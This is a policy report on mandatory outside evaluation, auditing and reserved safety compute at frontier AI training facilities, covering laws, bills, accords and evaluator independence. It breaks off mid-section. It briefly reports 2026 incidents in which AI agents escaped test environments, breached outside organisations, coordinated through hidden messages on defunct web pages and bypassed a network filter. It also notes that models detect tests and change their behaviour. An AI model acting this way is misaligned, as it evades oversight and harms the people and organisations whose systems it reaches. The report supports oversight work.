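# Mandatory independent evaluations and reserved safety compute at frontier AI training facilities

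## How a frontier training facility is used and what the two proposals ask of it

A frontier training facility is a data centre, or a group of data centres, where a company builds AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Two rules for these sites are under discussion. The first would require the company to let outside evaluators test its models, inspect its safety practices and, if they choose, delay the work. The second would reserve a fixed fraction of the computing power ("compute") for research into making the models less likely to cause harm.

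### One pool of chips

Training starts with pre-training, in which thousands of accelerators work in step for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. The company periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, software grades the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Much of the compute at this stage goes into producing the attempts, so the hardware activity can look a lot like that of a model answering customers.

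Large training runs are only part of a facility's workload. Researchers also continually run smaller experiments to find out whether a new algorithm or mix of data is worth trying at full scale. Staff use the models too, often as coding agents that write and launch research software. This internal deployment can start well before the model's public release. Paying customers also send in questions and jobs. Running a finished model to answer them is called inference, and it needs the same kind of chip as training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all of this work job by job, with separate entries for research and development, external inference, internal inference and monitoring. Monitoring is included because the classifiers that detect misuse also use chips.

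A given chip is only loosely tied to any one of these jobs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It did not disclose how it divides that compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion, or at most 27 percent, went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. The company also reported that customers wanted more compute than it had, so moving compute to safety research takes it away from another use that someone wanted.

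### Developer and operator

The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator, often a different company, owns or runs the data centre. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic while competing with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic also rents from smaller cloud companies. It may become an operator itself, since it plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

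One site can have several tenants, including rivals. Willison (2026) quotes the prospectus of SpaceX, which was then training its own model, Grok 5, at a site called Colossus II. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic capacity there and at the older Colossus site nearby. Either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so which companies train which models at these sites could change within a few months.

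A developer can also split one training run among several sites if the links between them are fast enough, and supporting work can go almost anywhere. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, describes an arrangement in which an outside company generates training data or reinforcement-learning attempts on its own chips and sends back the graded results. This makes it awkward to regulate by facility. A rule that applies to the building covers tenants with no frontier model and can miss half of a run that continues in another state. If the rule applies to the developer instead, somebody has to collect records from every landlord.

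### The incidents of 2026

The matter became pressing after a series of incidents in which the laboratories' own agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, reached systems outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a test of hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved and reports evidence that several agents worked together, passing messages secretly through defunct web pages and old wikis. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI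 training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. These incidents all happened during testing or training, so an inspection timed to a product launch would not have caught them.

### Testing a model, auditing a company, estimating a risk

People use "evaluation" loosely for three activities that need different access and answer different questions.

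In a model evaluation, researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse what it does. Some evaluations measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. The results provide some evidence, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure they mean much outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

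An audit examines the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They argue that risk arises from models, hardware and management acting together, and that a model can do harm without ever going on sale. The Hugging Face breach is a fair illustration. A model evaluation was already running when it happened, and the useful question would have been about the company's practices, specifically whether the test environment was really sealed.

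A forward-looking risk assessment is more ambitious because the assessor must estimate how likely a disaster is over some coming period, including from models that do not exist yet. AI Futures Project wants this because a review after the event is no use if the failure cannot be undone. Under its proposal, several assessors with the same access as employees estimate the risk a company will pose over a set period, and the government compares a weighted average of their estimates with a ceiling. The example ceiling is 1 percent existential risk per month, which AI Futures Project calls enormously high and compares with the American aviation rule of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Nobody has yet shown that assessors can produce such numbers reliably. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the closest precedent, a report by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, contains no quantitative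 risk estimates.

### Mandatory outside evaluation

The simplest form of the evaluation rule creates hold points, which are stages the developer may not pass until an outside evaluator has finished the required examination and the responsible authority has accepted the result. Examples are the start of a large training run and the first internal use of a new model.

The usual argument for independent evaluation is that a company should not evaluate its own work. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. A further argument for making evaluation mandatory is that developers can set the terms as long as it is voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants the law to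 require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is voluntary.

Some developers are now asking for mandatory rules themselves. OpenAI called on Congress in September to require independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports it. The outline would also give government the authority to block models it deems unsafe, and would give "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who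 work inside the developer for weeks or months. The two proposals put the hold points at different stages. A gate before deployment leaves the developer free to train the model and, depending on how the law defines deployment, to use it internally for months.

The main worry about the rule is that it would create a power to stop work based on a young science. Both the companies and the outside evaluators who spoke to NPR said that present methods fall far short of ensuring that AI systems always behave as people intend. An evaluator with weak tests can delay a harmless model or certify a dangerous one. This is a reason to examine practices and records too, since they do not become harder to interpret as the model becomes more capable, but doing so would not help a developer who loses two months to a false alarm.

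### The reserved share

The other rule requires a set percentage of compute to go to safety research. AI Futures Project suggests 25 percent, and would also require at least 70 percent to serve outside customers, leaving 5 percent for research that makes models more capable. It would start with a safety minimum closer to 5 percent and raise it only once the scheme seemed to be producing safety results without also producing much capability progress.

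The reason is incentives. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single laboratory in which an accelerator-hour (one chip running for one hour) spent on safety research neither earns money from customers nor advances the company's models. A developer with rivals close behind has reason to spend little on such research, even if everyone would be better off if all developers spent more. Some safety work also needs a lot of compute. AI Futures Project mentions large experiments done in advance and better monitoring of models while they run.

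Many supporters also want to slow capability research by leaving it fewer chips. In Gan's model, if the extra safety compute comes out of what customers would have used, new capabilities still arrive on their original dates. Only a cut to capability research delays them. So a person could favour the reserved share and oppose any slowdown, or want it mainly to cause one. The rule has no legal force anywhere so far and exists only as a handful of company promises, the best known being OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent.

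### Why the two proposals travel together

Both rules need an outsider who can see the developer's internal records. For the reserved share, someone has to check which jobs ran, on how many chips and for what purpose. Dean and Larsen propose that a third-party auditor do this for a disclosure that the company might publish every two weeks.

Compute allocation records also matter for evaluation, though the link is less obvious. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any restriction on AI development requires these records, because the natural way to evade a restriction is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. If an evaluator stops a training run at a hold point, for example, verifying the stop means confirming that the monitored chips are doing what the developer claims and that no unmonitored chips have resumed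 the run from the last checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues, who start from auditing rather than a wish to slow the industry, also include compute allocation in what an auditor should see.

Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project and favours a slowdown, says his confidence is medium. His argument is strong for rules that forbid or delay something but weaker for a plain model evaluation, which an evaluator can often do remotely without seeing any job logs. Evaluating models and auditing compute also take different skills, and someone good at catching a model in a lie may be bad at reconciling the records of 100,000 chips. The compute auditor, who checks how the compute was used, could be the evaluator or a separate body working under the same access agreement.

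### An example facility

Percentages are hard to picture, so it helps to fix one imaginary site, with a single developer, a single kind of chip and 100,000 accelerators. A year has 8,760 hours, and at full use the site therefore supplies

100,000 × 8,760 = 876,000,000 accelerator-hours a year.

| Use | Share | Accelerator-hours a year | Equivalent in chips running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 438 million | 50,000 |
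| Safety research | 5% | 43.8 million | 5,000 |
| Customers | 45% | 394.2 million | 45,000 |

Capability research here includes pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and any internal use of models that supports them. One percentage point of the facility's annual compute is 8.76 million accelerator-hours, or 1,000 chips running for a year. The 25 percent minimum would be 219 million hours, of which 175.2 million would have to come from customers or capability research.

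The split comes from Gan, who labels it an assumption. The figures he gives alongside it suggest that it overstates the shares going to customers and to safety work for at least one real developer. Anthropic's paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 percent in the example. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, compared with about 9 percent in the example (43.8 million of 481.8 million research hours).

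Full use is also an assumption. Spare chips, breakdowns and racks not yet in service all leave capacity idle, and an illustrative disclosure by Dean and Larsen lists 7 percent of compute as idle. At the example site, that would be about 61 million accelerator-hours a year, more than it uses for all its safety research.

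## Which laws and permits can require an outside evaluation

To require an outside evaluation at a frontier training facility, a government must attach the requirement to something its law covers. It could regulate the site, by making evaluation a condition of the data centre's land, permits, power or public money. It could also regulate the developer that trains the model, the cloud company that rents out the chips, or the model itself when it goes on sale. The choice determines who is fined for a violation and what a company would have to move, split or rent to avoid the requirement.

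| Where the duty attaches | Who has the duty | Trigger | Who enforces it | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Owner or operator of the data centre | A lease, permit, grid connection or subsidy | The landlord, permit office, utility or funder | Build on other land, or do without the subsidy |
| Cloud operator | The company renting out chips | A customer's order above a set size | A national regulator | Rent from several companies, or own the chips |
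| Developer | The company that trains the model | Revenue, compute used in training, or both | An attorney general or regulator | Stay under the revenue line, or move work to a separate company |
| Model | Whoever puts the model on the market | Compute used in training, followed by a release | A market regulator | Keep the model in-house or out of that market |

Most of these ways to require an outside evaluation are still hypothetical. Among the American laws described below, only an Illinois act requires a developer to use an outside auditor, and that requirement starts in 2028.

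### The site

The clearest attempt to base requirements on the site was Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites on their own land that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centres. A data centre counted as "frontier" if a company could use it, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matched or beat the state of the art. A data centre could therefore qualify before anyone had trained a model there.

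Three of the lease terms bear on evaluation and security:

- The leaseholder had to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These covered the buildings and equipment and also the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.
- The owner or operator had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department, "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models. The purpose was to assess risks to national security and other significant risks.
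- The owner or operator had to work with the government, "as appropriate", on regularly recurring assessments of what models developed on the site meant for national security.

The two departments had to include these terms only as far as they judged them consistent with their authority and with national defence, national security or the public interest.

The evaluation term was fairly weak but broad. It set no pass mark and no hold point, and the word "collaborative" suggests that the institute would have worked with the developer's consent. The term covered any model that a company built, obtained, altered, ran or kept at the site, or handled as part of its work there. That would have included a model trained in another state and only run on the leased site, and it is unclear whether a developer could have avoided the term by doing half of a training run elsewhere.

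The order allowed different companies to own, operate and use a data centre, but only the owners and operators had to sign the memorandum. A cloud company holding the lease would have promised evaluations of its customer's model. To keep that promise, it would have needed a clause in every rental contract requiring the customer to allow them.

Another term resembled a reserved share. It required owners and operators to make plans to offer start-ups and small firms computing power that frontier training did not need. The term set no percentage and did not mention safety research, but it shows that a landlord can bargain over how a tenant uses its chips.

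Section 4 of Executive Order 14318, as published by the White House, revokes Biden's earlier order. A note to the US Code reproduced by CounselStack dates the revocation to 23 July 2025, a little over six months after Biden signed the order and more than five months before the target date for starting construction. The new order still supports data centres but drops the conditions. Its section 3 directs the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, and does not require an evaluation in return.

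As the episode shows, a president might like the site route because a government can put terms in its own leases without a vote in Congress. But the route is fragile because the next government can remove those terms. A developer could also avoid them entirely by building on private land.

A state or county could make evaluation a condition of a building or environmental permit, which would bind whoever applied for it. The permit office would then have to enforce the condition, but it probably employs nobody who can test a model. It also normally issues a permit once, before construction, while the models inside the building change every few months. Local governments in Illinois may already have lost this option, since the state's new law reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

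If the grid connection were conditional on an evaluation, a company that didn't comply could lose its power, which is a harsher penalty. But cutting the power would stop every customer's work along with the chips, so a utility would hesitate to do it over a late evaluation report. A company could also avoid the condition by generating its own electricity. If a subsidy is conditional on an evaluation, the funder can withhold the money, but the requirement binds only companies that want the money enough to accept an evaluator.

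### The cloud operator

A duty on cloud operators would bar companies such as Amazon or Google from renting more than a certain amount of compute to a customer without a current evaluation. None of the statutes described here imposes such a duty. The nearest American precedent, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their chips to train large models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (CounselStack).

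The attraction is that a handful of operators can cut off a great many developers. The weakness is splitting, which simple arithmetic makes plain. Suppose that a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and that a training run gets 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply, then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million accelerator-hours.

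That is about 8 percent of what the example facility of 100,000 accelerators supplies in a year, so its operator would almost certainly notice. If the developer spreads the same run over ten operators, each sees a customer renting 10,000 chips for 29 days. Training across ten sites is slower and takes more engineering, but supporting work such as generating reinforcement-learning attempts is much easier to split. To detect this, a regulator would have to add up orders across competing operators.

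Two further problems are harder to fix. The rule would apply to Anthropic as a tenant at Colossus II but not to SpaceX training its own model there, because a developer that owns its chips has no landlord. Several of the biggest operators also sell their own models, so requiring them to check a rival's safety documents before renting to it would invite disputes about their motives even when they behaved well.

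### The developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) set the American pattern for regulating developers. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts heavier duties on those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess risk, but the law does not require the company to hire any.

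Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resemble the California law, but SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, also requires third-party audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require them, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York. California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, but these regulate the auditors. The European Union's AI Act instead lets a regulator decide when to evaluate a model.

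| Law | Outside check of the developer | Date that matters | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Required every year | Audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 53 | Optional | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Optional | State criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | None for declining an audit |
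| California AB 1405 | Optional, but auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | For auditors: removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | When the regulator chooses | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

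The Illinois law requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as Latham & Watkins explain. The central duty in these state laws is to follow a framework that the developer wrote, so an auditor could find perfect compliance with a weak framework.

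An annual audit doesn't work as a hold point either, because a developer could start a large training run the week after the auditor leaves and have the model in use long before the next visit. The audit might still catch problems a model test would miss, such as an unsealed test environment or a monitoring system that staff had switched off.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The Illinois maximum of $3 million equals about an hour and a half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If people outside the company learn of a failed audit, the bad publicity may matter more to a developer than the fine, particularly if it is about to sell shares or wants government contracts.

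Illinois's audit requirement applies to the company wherever its chips are, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving them out of the state. But the requirement also depends on revenue. A laboratory that raises several billion dollars from investors, spends it all on training and sells almost nothing does not need an audit, however capable its model is. The law also has to count related companies together, because a parent company could otherwise move its frontier work into a new subsidiary with no revenue for the preceding year.

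It is easy to define "affiliate" slightly wrong. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft for a federal law, defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or that another company controls, alone or jointly, in the same way. Read literally, this covers a subsidiary of a subsidiary but not a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which looks like a drafting mistake. Even a corrected definition would miss a contractor that generates training data for the developer under an ordinary commercial agreement, because neither company controls the other.

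New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). It requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it does not require an audit. A New York regulator can therefore punish a company that fails to report or reports falsely, but must largely rely on the company's own account of its safety work.

Neither of the two California laws on auditors requires an audit. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB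 813* (2026), no one has to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's successive digests, shows that an early draft offered developers voluntary certification by a private body. If someone later sued over injury or property damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that provision. Under the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. Developers may still want that evidence, but it is a much weaker incentive to volunteer. The change also removes the danger that a lax certifier could shield a careless company.

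AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2029 an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law. People will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can investigate it. These rules could help a future audit mandate work better, since California would already have a list of auditors and a way to remove bad ones. However, Illinois will need its first audits a year before California has to open its registry.

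### The model

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for large models apply to what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. On the assumptions used above, that is about 7 million accelerator-hours, or less than 1 percent of the example facility's annual compute. The company that places the model on the EU market, called the provider, must evaluate it and test it adversarially, but may use its own staff to do so.

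The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, provides the outside check. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to resolve doubts about compliance left by the provider's documents, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access. Under Article 93, it can also require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

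For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a 3 percent EU fine would be $600 million, which is 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. Illinois has the more regular check, however, because a developer in Europe might go years without an outside evaluation under Article 92 if the AI Office is short of staff or sees no reason for one. A voluntary Code of Practice supplements the EU act with more specific terms, including some on outside evaluators' time and resources.

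Developers cannot avoid the EU rule by splitting a training run among sites, because the threshold counts all operations spent on the model, wherever they took place. The rule depends on whether the model is placed on the EU market, regardless of where the provider has its headquarters. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and a developer can also withhold a model from Europe. A company that used its best model only for its own research could therefore be largely outside the AI Office's reach, although the incidents of 2026 showed that problems can occur before release.

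A compute threshold has another weakness, which also affects the American laws. It measures the computation used to train a model, and the amount needed to reach a given capability falls as algorithms improve. A developer with better algorithms may therefore reach a dangerous capability below the threshold, while an older, less capable model remains above it. Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can predict capability with much confidence.

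### Bills before Congress

A federal law could replace the state rules or add to them. The bill closest to an evaluation mandate is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft with the flawed definition of affiliates. The bill's requirements apply to developers and increase with a developer's size. They include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessment, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

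Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system, explains that the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work. The bill would set a standard of adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk and let verifiers improve their methods for judging whether it is met. This flexibility suits a field whose tests quickly go out of date, but it relies heavily on the verifiers and on an agency's ability to tell good ones from bad ones before anything goes wrong. Fathom wants the bill changed so that the government can press companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If Fathom's description is right, the bill requires outside audits but gives the government little power to act when an audit finds problems short of imminent catastrophe.

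OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company's September blueprint for Congress goes further in one respect by including evaluation gates before deployment.

Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in September that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Mark Warner of Virginia and two fellow Democrats introduced a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework under which independent auditors would verify that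 a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model. Developers would have to give testers the access they needed (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

Advocacy groups want Congress to cover internal use as well. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". This would cover internal use before public release, which an evaluation required only for release would miss. The letter sets out principles but does not specify who would have to pass an audit or which activities would require one.

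The largest dispute is over whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws regulating AI models for three years but leave alone state laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The Illinois audit looks much more like regulation of model development than of use, so such a law could cancel it before or soon after the first audit. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories ask instead for a federal minimum that states may exceed. A single national audit would save developers from answering to fifty attorneys general. The risk for supporters of audits is that Congress would replace the one requirement already enacted with a weaker or later one.

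By early October none of these proposals had become law. MeriTalk reported that senators had left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. Amodei's outline, which called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, followed on 30 November.

### The voluntary baseline

No federal statute covers outside evaluation, so federal policy rests on two voluntary arrangements from 2026. The first, an executive order of 2 June, sets up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release. Developers can decline to take part, according to Newsday (2026). The framework is confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks President Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell what the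 government examines or what it does with a bad result.

The second is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. It applies to the company and covers both training and deployment, so it is broader than the June order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company agrees to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the results.

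The Accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each signatory therefore chooses its own auditor, and the companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. A signatory that stops taking part faces no penalty under the Accord. Trump called the arrangement self-policing. Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the data centres where other companies train models, did not sign.

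The Accord still has some value as a baseline. A company that has promised the public an outside audit will find it harder to argue that audits are impossible or would expose its secrets. The Federal Trade Commission might also be able to act against a false promise as a deceptive business practice, though nobody has tested that here. Policy could change again soon, since the government's new Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

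### Regulating the company or the facility

A hypothetical developer based in California has $2 billion in revenue, trains on rented chips in Texas, and sells its models in Illinois and Europe. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require it to have an annual audit. The EU's AI Office can demand access to any of its largest models on the European market. California and New York will require it to publish its safety practices, and California will also require it to disclose any use of outside evaluators. These laws do not require the company that rents out the chips to arrange an evaluation or to refuse a customer that has not had one.

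If the developer stops releasing its newest model and uses it only to speed up its own research, the EU has much less power over the developer. The Illinois audit continues because it depends on the company's revenue, not on the model's release. This is the best practical argument for regulating the company rather than the model or the building. The company decides what to train, who may use it and how carefully to seal a test environment, and it remains when a model is replaced or a lease ends. A regulator that oversaw buildings would have to start again with each new tenant.

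Company-based rules are also cheaper to apply. Accountants already measure revenue, and one audit of a developer's practices can cover twenty models and a dozen sites. Brundage and colleagues view risk as coming from models, hardware and management acting together, which also favors company-based rules because only the company controls all three.

Rules for a site are harder to avoid than rules for a developer. A developer can quickly form a subsidiary, hire a contractor it does not control, or stay below a revenue threshold while spending heavily on training, but it cannot hide 100,000 accelerators or quickly move them to another country. A foreign developer with no sales in Illinois or Europe could rent American chips without being subject to either law, whereas a rule for the site would apply as soon as it started using them. If an authority ever needs to stop a training run, someone has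 to stop particular chips in a particular building, whatever the law says about the company.

Supporters of company-based rules can answer part of this by having the law count spending on training as well as revenue, so that a rich laboratory with no customers would still have to be audited. They have a weaker answer for foreign tenants and for developers that deny using a site at all. For those cases, the law must at least require the site's operator to record who rented how many chips and when, and to let inspectors in. An operator can do both, but it could not have delivered the evaluation that Executive Order 14141 called for, since the model might belong to somebody else.

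## Who appoints and pays the evaluators

If a developer can choose its own auditor for a yearly audit such as Illinois's, it can hire the candidate that seems easiest to work with and switch to another the next year if it dislikes the report. Auditors who want to be rehired know this, so their reports can come to favour the client even if no one offers a bribe.

Brundage and colleagues think an auditor's fee should never depend on the findings, but they doubt this is enough, because the auditor may still expect to lose future work or access to models if its report is harsh. The worry about access applies even to an evaluator that charges nothing, since it can study unreleased models only as long as the developers allow it.

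Other ties can do similar damage. Many people qualified to evaluate frontier models own shares in the developers, and some may hope to work for them. An evaluator may also sell the developer other products or services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

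In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor's independence is in doubt once one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of its yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues expect that limit to be hard to meet in frontier AI, which has few clients. An evaluator whose income came equally from four developers would get 25 percent from each.

### Anthropic's paid and unpaid evaluators

Anthropic is paying one outside evaluator and working with another that refuses payment. On 18 September 2026 it announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. They will test models and safeguards, and try to make the models misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

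Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that announcing both at once was awkward. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* explains that the deal is not exclusive. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work for other developers.

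More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's evaluation fees, but the companies have other business together. They run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt its sales.

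On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The joint business group appears to violate the condition on other commercial business. But the quoted conditions allow the developer to pay the evaluator a flat fee, even if the developer alone decides whether to renew the contract.

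METR takes no money from AI companies. It accepted no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026), and it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free model time from the companies.

Six METR researchers now have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared this arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because regulators send those inspectors, while Anthropic invited METR. OpenAI has gone further in controlling appointments, because its November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors let it approve each member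 of the team in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies can no longer hire their own auditors comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

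A 1996 High Court order required yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. The plants in the study hired private firms, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards appeared strong. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

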